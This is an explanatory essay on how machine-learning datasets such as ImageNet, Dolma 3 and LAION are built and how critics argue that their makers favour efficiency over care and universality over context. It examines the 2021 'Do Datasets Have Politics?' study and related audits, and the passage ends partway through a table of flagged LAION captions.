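# Values in machine-learning datasets: efficiency and care, universality and context, and the critique of how datasets are made

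## How machine-learning datasets are made and where choices enter

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a programmer gathers pictures of both, labels each one "cat" or "dog", and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels. The examples form a dataset. Other datasets serve as tests, and researchers judge much of the field's progress by scores on a few shared tests.

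Critics argue that large machine-learning datasets reflect the priorities of the people who made them and are not neutral samples of the world. In the best-known version of this argument, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna studied 114 publications on computer vision datasets in 2021. They concluded that dataset makers tend to favour efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over an acknowledged standpoint, and work on models over work on data. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what dataset makers do at each step and how much choice each step leaves them.

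### Training data, benchmarks and labels

A training dataset is the set of examples from which a model learns. Developers usually hold back some data so that they can test the model on examples it was not trained on. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to working with datasets, compares the training data to a student's study guide and the test data to the final exam.

A benchmark dataset is a test of this kind that many groups share, together with a way of scoring it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the competing models on the test part. Funders liked this early on because scores let them see whether their money was buying progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks have since gone from a tool for funding decisions to machine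 learning's main method of evaluation, and new techniques now gain acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score.

Labels and scores also define a model's task. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of defining a task. One is to describe it in words, such as turning recorded speech into a transcript. The other is to point to the pairs in the dataset, such as specific recordings and their transcripts. A model is trained only on the pairs, so if they don't match the description, it learns the task the pairs define. For example, the survey mentions models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from marks specific to the hospital that took the image.

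A dataset can make a doubtful task look sound. In a 2020 German competition, the organisers asked for systems that could reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades from the students' short written answers alone. As Paullada and colleagues point out, setting this task suggested that such answers contain enough information to predict IQ, and that IQ is worth predicting. For the same reason, they prefer the term "target labels" to the common "ground truth". Orr and Kang (2024) find it nearly impossible to think of a recognised machine-learning task separately from the benchmarks that have come to define it.

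Curation covers all the choices that turn raw material into a dataset: collecting, selecting, filtering, labelling, documenting and maintaining. Even the choice of recording equipment limits what the data can show. In Ciston's example, an infrared camera records the heat of a face but not the colour of its eyes. The research project Knowing Machines interviewed 18 dataset makers and found the same difficulties across fields: scale, resources, shortcuts and accountability.

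### From the studio to the web

Early datasets were mostly small, and people made them by hand. For FERET, a face dataset of the 1990s, researchers photographed volunteers in arranged sittings. For the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper and other text from the same period, trained annotators (people who label examples) marked the grammar of each sentence. As late as 2009, two of the more carefully labelled image collections, LabelMe and Lotus Hill, held about 30,000 and 50,000 pictures.

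By then the photo site Flickr alone had more than 3 billion photos. Paullada and colleagues describe how researchers came to dismiss skilled annotation as slow and expensive, and turned to scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites. To label the material, researchers used crowdwork, in which many people do small parts of a large job through a website and earn a little for each task.

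Developers came to prize large datasets because models trained on them performed better. Models with millions of adjustable numbers need many examples, and in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on more than a million labelled web pictures. Developers of language models later found that prediction error falls steadily as training text and computing power grow together. Paullada and colleagues call it a myth that size alone makes a system general. Their criticism is compatible with these results, because more data of a given kind lowers error on that kind but helps much less with kinds that nobody collected.

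### Making an image dataset: ImageNet

ImageNet, which a group at Princeton University introduced in 2009, is a collection of web pictures sorted by the nouns that describe them. It eventually reached 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018).

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts from general to specific, so that a husky is a working dog, a dog, a canine and so on up to mammal. This was a sensible shortcut, because WordNet already separates the crane that is a bird from the crane that is a machine. But borrowing it also gave the model an English dictionary's way of dividing up the world. ImageNet had 147 categories of dog, and one for "two-year-old horse", which is hard to identify from a picture. The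 team also chose 12 branches of WordNet to start with, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit.

The team next collected images by entering each concept's names into several image search engines. Only about one search result in ten was accurate, so they gathered far more images than they needed, on average more than 10,000 candidates per concept. To find more, they chose to translate the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, which all had WordNets that could supply accurate translations. A photograph captioned only in Swahili presumably had little chance of being found.

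Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, then filtered the candidate images. They saw a batch of images beside the concept's definition and marked those that contained the object. They were checking a label that the search had already supplied, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the workers saw no alternatives, such as a similar class.

Workers disagreed, especially about fine distinctions, so Deng and colleagues calculated how far to trust their votes. For each concept, at least ten workers judged every image in a first sample, and the team used their answers to estimate the probability that an image with a given tally showed the concept. Two votes in favour and none against gave a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until it passed a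 set level of confidence.

People chose that level too. Benjamin Recht and others later rebuilt the dataset by following the original procedure and, according to Paullada and colleagues, found that different thresholds for agreement among workers produced vastly different datasets.

Deng and colleagues had a separate group check the pictures for 80 randomly chosen concepts and reported that 99.7% were correct. The check covered only whether the named object was somewhere in the picture. Many photographs contain several objects, but ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, which may name something half hidden in the background.

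Finally, the team put the database on a public website. From 2010 an annual contest used a selection of 1,000 categories, which became the famous benchmark and determined what vision models had to recognise for a decade of research. The contest's organisers write in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they chose these categories with a mixture of automatic rules and manual work. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the 2012 contest data, not the whole database.

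### Making a web-text dataset: Dolma 3

The first stage of training a language model does not require annotators. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, which already contains the correct answers. The important choice at this stage is which text to use.

Many machine-learning datasets start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that *CORTEX* (2026) describes as free to use for any purpose, including commercial ones. In 2019, Google researchers filtered one month of Common Crawl to make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English text. The German non-profit LAION also used Common Crawl to make LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly six billion web images with their captions, which it released in 2022.

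Dolma 3 is a recent example with unusually full documentation. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built it to train its open language model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the steps.

The team took most of its web pages from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, ending in December 2024, and so accepted Common Crawl's choices about which pages to visit. Software then stripped out the page code and kept the running text, but someone decides what counts as the text. The tool the team used does not reliably recover details such as the publication date, according to *CORTEX*, which adds a second tool to save them. In its comparison of four other well-known pipelines, including C4's, none keeps such details. A model trained on the resulting text often has only the wording to distinguish a page from 2013 from one written last year.

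Filtering began with 252.6 billion documents. The team removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A small program guessed the language of each page, and the team kept only those with English text. Someone also has to choose how confident the program must be. *CuraWeb* (2026), another dataset from the same archive, kept a page if the program's confidence that it was English exceeded 0.5. After these filters, 38.8 billion documents remained in Dolma 3, about 15% of the original number.

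Removing exact duplicates cut the pool by two thirds, and removing near-duplicates and repeated passages brought it to 9.7 billion documents. The team kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-identical pages, a reasonable rule that also erases earlier versions. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that deduplication discards a weak sign of quality, the number of copies of a document. The team therefore planned to reintroduce repetition later for documents that a quality filter (an automatic scorer of text) rated highly.

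The last choice is the mix, meaning how much of each source goes into training, and the team used test results to guide it. It trained many very small models, each on a different mix, and scored them on a set of benchmark tasks. It used the scores to fit an equation for each task that predicts performance from the mix, then solved for the mix with the best predicted average, with a limit on how often any text could repeat. The main sources in the resulting mix were as follows.

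| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in final mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Code tripled and maths pages more than quadrupled, while the amount of general web text fell by almost half. The procedure is more or less objective once the tasks are set, but the team chose the tasks and says it prioritised science, medical and laboratory knowledge, maths and code. If it had chosen tasks about poetry or local history, the procedure would probably have produced a different mix. The team also considered a source for this main stage only if it could supply enough tokens to affect the model, and saved small but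 valuable sources for later stages.

### Where things stand in 2026

The leading companies still begin with pretraining, the long first stage of learning from web text and other bulk material, but they add much other data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Besides Common Crawl and its own crawling, the company lists material from partners, conversations with users who have not opted out, and synthetic data, which is text or images that other AI models generate. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office and other knowledge work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, including commercially licensed data and some from physical texts that the company acquired.

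Annotators are involved again after pretraining. In a common method, an annotator picks the better of two answers from the model, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports hiring workers through data work platforms for this kind of selection and for safety testing. Somebody has to write the workers' instructions and decide what "better" means. The system card does not cover this, and it describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

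Such reticence is normal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI developers, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, with training data among the most opaque areas. The new edition added indicators and companies, so the two averages are not quite comparable. EU law now requires public summaries like the two above, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the researchers could find none. The summaries it has graded from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all get a C or C+ for transparency. Outsiders can learn roughly what kinds of data went into those companies' models, but they cannot follow the filtering and mixing decisions as they can for Dolma 3.

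## What it means to say that a dataset embodies values

The records of how ImageNet and Dolma 3 were made show many choices, but not every choice is a moral or political one. Critics who say that a dataset "embodies values" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that a dataset embodies values can mean, at its mildest, that its makers state their priorities in their papers. ImageNet's organisers, for example, write that they want a highly accurate dataset. A stronger claim is that these priorities shape what the dataset contains. The Dolma 3 team's preference for maths and code affected how much of each went into the final mix. The strongest claim is that the contents themselves express moral or political views. The racial slurs that Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found among ImageNet's categories for people in 2019 are a fairly clear case. It is harder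 to make this claim about a collection of dog photographs.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) defines a value, following the philosophy of science, as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. By this definition, accuracy and low cost are values just as much as justice is. It is therefore much easier to show that datasets embody values than to show that any of those values are political.

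### An audit of human-feedback data

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) looked for values in the contents of human-feedback data, such as annotators' choices between two answers from a model. The team searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for papers on "human value" and sorted the themes into seven categories, such as "Wisdom/Knowledge" and "Justice/Human & Animal Rights". Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 exchanges from a dataset Anthropic had published. On a trial set of 200 exchanges, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

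"Information Seeking" accounted for 37% of the exchanges, "Wisdom/Knowledge" for 31% and the justice category for 3%. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole Anthropic dataset and two others. The justice category was the smallest in all three, and in one it made up only 0.04%. The researchers conclude that the datasets favour useful information over social and civic values, and they worry about using models trained on them in fields such as medicine and law enforcement.

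The study's examples suggest that the categories mostly record what people asked about. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as "Information Seeking", and a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as "Wisdom/Knowledge". The study's results support this reading. Anthropic's dataset pairs each answer an annotator chose with one they rejected, so the two groups should differ if the labels captured annotators' values. They hardly differ. "Wisdom/Knowledge" makes up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and the justice category makes up 1.76% of both. The two answers in a pair follow the same conversation, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text, so in long exchanges it may never have reached the part where they differ.

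Individual records are better evidence. In one exchange, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the annotator chose an answer that goes along with the request and proposes redefining the word "woman". Training on that record would push a model towards such replies. But the annotator had only two answers to choose from and may have picked this one because the other was worse. To show that a preference dataset leans towards some view, an auditor would have to find a consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers to the same questions.

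### How the 2021 study worked

Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, studied mainly what dataset makers had written. They began with 50,694 computer vision papers from the proceedings of the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes most of the field's leading conferences. They used the papers' keywords to list tasks, such as pedestrian detection or guessing a person's age, then randomly sampled papers for each task and noted the datasets those papers used. They found more datasets by following references and added 66 face datasets from an earlier study, which probably tilted the final collection of 487 datasets towards faces.

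They took the 13 of these with more than 4,000 citations and sampled another 100 in proportion to how common each type was. Of the 113 datasets, 47 concern faces, 25 bodies and 41 neither. They coded ImageNet's major papers separately, bringing the total to 114 publications, dated from 1994 to 2020.

For a structured analysis, they recorded 95 variables for each dataset, such as whether it contains people, who labelled it and whether the data is still available. For a thematic analysis, they collected every statement suggesting that something was important or good, such as the wish of ImageNet's organisers for "accurate annotations". They labelled these statements line by line and grouped the labels into themes. From both analyses they derived four values that dataset makers embrace, each with a "silenced value" that the makers overlook or implicitly downgrade.

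- Efficiency over care: dataset makers wanted a lot of data quickly and cheaply, and paid less attention to the people who appear in it or label it.
- Universality over contextuality: they aimed to cover the visual world in general, and seldom said which place, time or use the data suited.
- Impartiality over positionality: they tried to remove human bias from collection and labelling, and rarely described who the collectors and annotators were.
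- Model work over data work: they wrote at length about algorithms, and briefly about how they gathered and maintained the data.

The evidence for the pairs of values combines counts and interpretation. Scheuerman and colleagues give exact figures for the structured variables, but for most themes they list examples. For instance, they name eleven datasets whose papers discuss the time and cost of annotation, but do not say whether the list is complete. The examples show that the attitude exists in some well-known papers, but not how common it is among the 114.

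The sample is also old, with an average publication year of 2011. That is before neural networks became dominant in computer vision and well before 2018, when researchers first proposed "datasheets", a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, so a typical paper in the sample came too early to use them. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that the larger collection has almost the same average date, so the sample represents the datasets they gathered. They expect the findings to apply to other areas of machine learning but recommend studying each area separately. This caution seems right for web text, since the first stage of training a language model involves no annotators.

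### From choices to priorities

The reasoning behind the four pairs can be set out in four premises:

1. Making a dataset requires choices.
2. Those choices reflect priorities.
3. What authors write, and what they leave out, reveals the priorities.
4. The priorities affect the people who use the resulting systems and the people in the data.

Making a dataset requires choices, but these don't necessarily reflect the makers' priorities, because makers also work under constraints. Mechanical Turk workers labelled one dataset of outdoor scenes for less than $250 in total, according to its makers. That could reflect a preference for cheap labour or just a small grant. One way to distinguish priorities from constraints is to look at what makers do when they have money to spend. Scheuerman and colleagues found that some spent considerable time and money checking labels, and justified this by saying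 it would lead to better algorithms. Few papers describe a comparable effort to get permission from the people in the pictures. At least for the better-funded projects, this difference seems to reflect priorities more than a shortage of funds.

Scheuerman and colleagues hold conferences, journals and universities responsible as well as individual dataset makers. If a researcher can't easily publish a dataset without a new algorithm, the paper will be about the algorithm. On this view, that constraint is evidence of what the field values. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the conclusion to one about the field's incentives, from which we can learn little about what any particular dataset maker cares about.

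### What silence shows

Scheuerman and colleagues treat what a paper leaves out, even when it is present in the data, as a sign of what its authors do not value. This is their most contestable step, because how much an omission proves depends on how likely the authors would have been to mention something they valued.

Only 4 of the 63 publications that used human annotators mention whether the annotators were paid. But at least 23 used outside workers, mostly from Mechanical Turk, so the researchers must have paid somebody. The omission shows that they did not think pay worth reporting, but not that they paid nothing or paid badly.

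Conference papers are short, which is an obvious objection to inferring values from what they emphasise. Birhane and colleagues, who studied research papers in a similar way, argue that the limited space is useful because it forces authors to make hard choices about what to emphasise. The objection is also weaker for the 2021 study because the team read websites and slide decks, where space is less scarce, as well as papers, and because authors often found room for small technical details. The makers of CMU Multi-PIE, a face dataset, report that they used 15 cameras, 18 flashes and a set of Linux computers.

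Authors may also care about something and leave it out of their papers because reviewers won't reward it. Birhane and colleagues accept that researchers write papers to win reviewers' approval, and say that the papers therefore show what authors believe the community values. Again, the evidence supports a conclusion about the community more than about its individual members. Conventions can also change quickly. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, began requiring statements about social impact in 2020, and the appearance of those statements is weak evidence that researchers' own values changed that year.

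Every paper leaves out far more than it includes, so an analyst who calls a particular omission "silenced" needs a view about what belonged there. Scheuerman and colleagues take theirs from social computing, a field that studies how people use computers together and already values context and reflection on the researcher's own position. A lawyer might have listed copyright, and an environmental scientist electricity use. The four omissions can still matter, but the choice of these four comes partly from the analysts.

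Members of the same team had already planned to go beyond documents. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose a "genealogy" of datasets, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for tracing how practices that now seem natural came about. Besides reading papers, they want to interview the people who made influential datasets, trace how certain benchmarks gained authority, and observe work in computer science laboratories in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal. The negotiations and assumptions behind a dataset, they argue, often leave no written record. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna co-wrote both papers, so it makes sense to read the 2021 study as the first part of a larger project.

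### Would other readers find the same values?

Researchers who code texts often have two people label the same items independently and report a score for how well they agree. Scheuerman and colleagues chose not to compute one. They argue that the coding required an understanding of how people make datasets, and that readers could reasonably dispute individual cases. They divided up the datasets, and Scheuerman coded most of them. Each author then checked five random datasets coded by each of the others, and they discussed their disagreements.

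This is probably enough for simple facts, such as whether a paper gives a web address, especially since the team published its codebook and coded data. It is less satisfying for statements about values. If readers can dispute individual cases, they have more reason to want to know how often two coders would disagree.

The authors' own commitments raise a similar worry. All three did the work at Google and study fairness in machine learning, and they concede that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. They call this openness a strength of the study. It helps readers allow for the authors' views, but it doesn't show whether vision researchers would recognise the four pairs, which interviews could.

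Birhane and colleagues provide a partial check. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences, starting with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and adding other values as they found them, for a total of 59. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, 68% did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention possible harm. Absences found this way are firmer evidence because the team decided in advance on some of the values it would look for.

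Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but they scored only 0.45 on a version of kappa that corrects for chance in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. The gap probably arises because most values are absent from most papers, so two people can often agree just by marking nothing. The annotators agreed much more strongly on which values were most common.

The study's history supports the same conclusion. *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane's doctoral thesis (2021), reports an earlier version of the analysis with 67 values and lower figures for the same papers.

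| Value | Papers in the thesis version | Papers in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalization | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |

The same six values lead both lists in nearly the same order, but every percentage differs by about ten points. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers, and the same is presumably true of the themes in the 2021 study.

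The two studies agree in part. Generalization in one resembles universality in the other, and both teams found little discussion of the people affected in the papers they examined. Their uses of "efficiency" match less closely. Scheuerman and colleagues mean saving time and money on data, whereas Birhane and colleagues mostly mean models that need less computing power or fewer examples, often so that researchers can build bigger ones. Both teams also share a critical outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had opposing views.

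Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) studied values on a far larger scale in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, though they looked at research abstracts in general rather than dataset papers. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used word lists to find those values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which fits the earlier results. Papers on the ethics of computing and on how people use computers were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention efficiency, so these priorities differ within computer science.

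Faster ways of identifying values also have drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues treat stock phrases such as "create a dataset" as signs that authors value novelty, but a word list can only detect the values that someone included in it. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot.

### From priorities to effects

Scheuerman and colleagues rely on other research for the premise that priorities affect people, because they did not train models or measure such effects themselves. Priorities can affect the people in the data directly. Someone whose photograph was included in a dataset without permission has a complaint regardless of what a model learns from it. The effect on users is less direct and depends on how researchers turn a priority into a score.

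One example, from Birhane and colleagues, is that researchers usually measure performance as the share of correct answers, with every test item weighted equally. Suppose a benchmark has 95 pictures of people from one group and 5 from another. A model that gets every picture of the first group right and every picture of the second group wrong still scores 95%. The score hides this failure even if nobody holds a view about either group.

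A dataset can also affect what a whole field works on. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, ask why AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest was so influential. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Neural networks from another group had already won four vision competitions since May 2011, with much less effect. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made the difference. In 2010 the older PASCAL contest had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images. Researchers concluded that they could make progress by adding data and computing power, and they increasingly judged models by how well they performed with plenty of both, the conditions that suit neural networks best. According to Dotan and Milli, this shift favours organisations that can afford the computing power,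 increases energy use and encourages the mass collection of personal data.

Dotan and Milli's history is plausible, though it rests on a single case. Neural networks went on to succeed at far more than recognising pictures, so the researchers who bet on scale were right about a great deal. Dotan and Milli could accept all of this, because their point is that people chose to score models on accuracy alone, which ignores how much data and energy the models use.

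This kind of argument goes back to the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" gave the 2021 study its title. His best-known example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. He argued that the planner Robert Moses wanted them low to keep out buses, and with them many poor and Black visitors to the beaches, though later writers have disputed the story. Winner also argued that some technologies suit certain political arrangements whatever their designers want, as nuclear power suits tight central control. The case against datasets mostly resembles this second argument. Dotan and Milli need to show only that huge datasets favour organisations with the means to use them, even if ImageNet's makers did not want to help large companies.

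### Whether datasets could be free of values

A sceptic might accept that existing datasets reflect moral and political priorities but argue that makers should do more to keep those priorities out. Philosophers call the general form of this view the value-free ideal. It allows values to influence which questions scientists study and which experiments they refuse to do, but not what they conclude from the evidence. For a dataset, this would mean that a maker may collect medical scans out of concern for patients, but should label each scan only according to what it shows.

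The philosopher Heather Douglas is known for an argument based on "inductive risk". Evidence is never complete, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The ImageNet team faced this problem when deciding how confident it had to be in a label. Whether an 83% chance that a picture shows a Burmese cat is good enough depends on what the label is for. Mislabelling a cat's breed does little harm, but mislabelling a tumour scan could do a lot.

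Standards that look purely scientific can also carry social values. Dotan and Milli take an example from the philosopher Helen Longino. If scientists prefer new theories that are consistent with established ones, and the established ones are sexist, the new ones will be sexist too. Similarly, when the ImageNet team adopted WordNet's categories, it also adopted the slurs among them.

Neither objection implies that datasets are unreliable. Scheuerman and colleagues cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that inquiry guided by values can still meet ordinary standards of evidence. For example, a team can choose a subject for political reasons and still label the data carefully.

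Defenders of the value-free ideal have a practical reply to the problem of inductive risk. Dataset makers could publish the votes as well as the final labels, so that each user could set a threshold to suit their own purpose. This would work quite well for ImageNet's cats, but it would not help with the choice of categories, because the workers voted only on categories the team gave them.

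## Efficiency and care

The first of the four pairs contrasts efficiency with care. Efficiency means getting a lot of usable data for little time, money and labour, while care means slow, deliberate attention to the people whose data and labour go into a dataset. Care includes asking for their consent, paying them, and looking after the data responsibly, which archivists call stewardship.

Efficiency is a reasonable goal. If each label costs half as much, a team with a fixed grant can label twice as many images and will probably train a better model. Scheuerman and colleagues object that dataset makers neglected care in pursuing efficiency. The makers of ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes, put a lot of effort into software that let large numbers of untrained people do the labelling. Few dataset makers wrote about how they treated the people who worked on their datasets.

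### How care differs from accuracy, legality and privacy

The ethics of care is a branch of moral philosophy that grew out of feminist work in the 1980s. It starts from the fact that people depend on one another, rather than from rights or general rules as other theories do. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four stages: noticing a need, accepting responsibility for meeting it, doing the work competently, and finding out how the recipient responds. Makers of scraped datasets can rarely complete the last stage because they have no contact with the people in the data.

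María Puig de la Bellacasa extended these ideas to science and technology in *Matters of Care* (2017). She describes care as practical upkeep as well as a feeling and an obligation. For a dataset, upkeep means answering removal requests and correcting errors for years after the paper comes out. She also warns that care can oppress. A dataset maker who decides for other people what is harmful may delete material those people wanted to keep, as the makers of C4 did with a list of banned words.

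Care is easy to confuse with quality control, which checks whether the data suits its purpose. A team that scrapes private photographs has acted without care, even if it labels every one correctly.

Legal compliance is also different from care, as YFCC100M shows. The dataset contains 100 million Flickr photographs and videos under Creative Commons licences, which allow certain kinds of reuse. The photographer grants the licence and may never have asked the people in the picture. Other researchers took faces from the collection to make MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that companies, governments and police used to improve surveillance. One of YFCC100M's makers discussed this with Orr and Crawford (2024) in *Building Better Datasets* and regretted how the team had handled privacy concerns: "We only addressed them legally."

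Privacy engineering uses technical measures, such as blurring faces or replacing real records with synthetic ones, to make people harder to identify. These measures can prevent harm. But a team can apply them without asking people whether they want to take part, and the measures do not help underpaid annotators.

### What dataset papers report

In the 2021 study, 100 of the datasets contained people. Dataset makers mentioned approval by an ethics board for five of these, and mentioned privacy in any way for five others. Hardly any makers said whether they paid their annotators, as noted in the previous section.

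The figure for ethics boards partly reflects the rules, since university boards in the United States usually don't count scraping public web pages as research on human subjects. Many teams therefore had no approval to report. These rules don't explain the silence about privacy, which anyone can discuss without a board. The makers of one dataset of nude images taken from the web mentioned neither privacy nor ethics.

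Later evidence on consent is similar. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, examined 125 image datasets taken from websites, public places and public records. Of these, 101 showed ordinary people, not only celebrities or politicians. The makers of only two mentioned consent. One team had permission from 50 Facebook users, though perhaps not from the friends who also appeared in the pictures. The other had permission from copyright holders, who may not be the people shown. Three of the 125 datasets came with a way to request removal. The sample includes 22 datasets from the 2021 study, so it is not a fully independent check.

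Omissions are weak evidence of what a dataset's makers value, but in at least one case the makers explained their choice. The IIITD Plastic Surgery Face Database contains photographs of the same people before and after surgery. Its makers wrote that privacy made such pictures "extremely difficult" to collect, so they scraped them from the web, on the grounds that people upload their pictures voluntarily. This is a poor justification, because if patients are reluctant to give such pictures to researchers, the ones online were probably posted for some other purpose, such as advertising a clinic or advising other patients.

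By contrast, the makers of CAFE, a set of photographs of children's facial expressions, asked parents for consent and submitted the project to an ethics board. The board treated the children as a vulnerable group and required the team to set out possible harms and benefits. The team also described the 100 students who rated the pictures, and was the only one in the 2021 study to store its data in an institutional repository. Scheuerman and colleagues still think the team could have discussed the ethics of how others might use the data and paid both the children and the raters.

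The comparison is somewhat unfair, since researchers who photograph children in a studio have to ask the parents for permission. Studio pictures are also slow to make and less varied than pictures from the web, so CAFE could not replace a large scraped dataset. But the plastic surgery team knew that people had privacy objections and found a way around them. This is clearer evidence that researchers put efficiency before care than papers that don't mention privacy.

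An ethics board's approval does not guarantee care. The researchers who made DukeMTMC filmed students walking across a university campus and broke the protocol their board had approved. Others later found that surveillance programmes aimed at Uyghurs in China were using the dataset, and its makers withdrew it in June 2019. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, papers cited it 337 times that year and 552 times in 2021. Not every citation means that someone used the data, but third parties still offered copies, which the makers could not recall.

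### Interviews with dataset makers

It is hard to tell from papers alone whether dataset makers didn't care about people or didn't have the time. The interviews behind the Knowing Machines findings help answer this. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) approached 47 makers and interviewed 18 between July and September 2022, including people who worked on C4, Common Crawl and LAION-5B. Most of those who agreed worked at universities or non-profits, and company employees were generally reluctant to talk, so the interviews provide little evidence about work inside large companies. Those who agreed may also have thought about these problems more than those who refused.

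Many dataset makers treated size as the obvious starting point. McAuley, who made a dataset of Amazon product reviews, began by asking how large a dataset of that kind anyone could collect. Makers of large datasets rarely looked at the data once they had it. One of C4's makers said that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit, especially via manual means". At Common Crawl, only one person, Nagel, had the skills to collect and release the data. Nagel chose tasks that could be finished quickly, and preferred improving future crawls to cleaning up old ones.

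Money and deadlines also affected who was in the data. A team filming people as they assembled IKEA furniture recruited mostly computer science students, and only a quarter of them were women. The team wanted a better balance but couldn't afford to keep recruiting, and it didn't want to throw away footage. When the researchers ran existing body-tracking software on the footage, it worked less well on the women. They suspected that differences in clothing, including headscarves, were part of the reason.

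When Orr and Crawford asked who was responsible for a dataset's effects, its makers often pointed to lawyers or users. A nine-person project at Google produced C4, and one member said nobody on it was "the dataset person". Google's lawyers let the team publish only instructions for rebuilding the data from Common Crawl, not the data itself. Orr and Crawford call the result "accountability distancing". In Tronto's terms, many of these makers had noticed a need, but nobody had clearly accepted responsibility for meeting it.

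The interviews therefore support a milder version of the 2021 criticism, in which the makers have scruples but too few resources to act on them. However, McAuley admitted that the team had not thought much about consent and privacy, "or maybe we never would have done this in the first place". If that is right, a lack of time was not the only problem, because a more careful team might not have made the dataset at all.

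By contrast, Cornebise, another of the makers, was on a team that never released its dataset of satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur, Sudan. The team withheld it because no public map of the villages existed and an armed group could have used the images to find them.

### Whether scale drowns out bad data

Several dataset makers told Orr and Crawford that low-quality material would have little effect in a large enough dataset, and some thought the same of harmful material. If they were right, makers of large datasets could safely skip much of the checking.

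More data can make up for random errors. Suppose one in ten captions under pictures of cats names some other object, chosen at random. "Cat" will still appear far more often than any particular wrong word, so a model will learn the right association, and more data of the same kind will strengthen it. Errors that all point the same way don't cancel out. If captions regularly insult a certain group of people, a model trained on more of those captions will learn the insult more firmly.

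In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested the belief on two datasets from the German non-profit LAION, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B). They ran samples of captions from each through a program that scores how hateful, targeted at a group, or aggressive a text is, and flagged a caption if any of the three scores was above 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
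|---|---|---|
| Captions checked | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Share flagged | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| Estimated flagged captions in the whole dataset | 1.21 to 1.26 million | 7.9 to 8.6 million |

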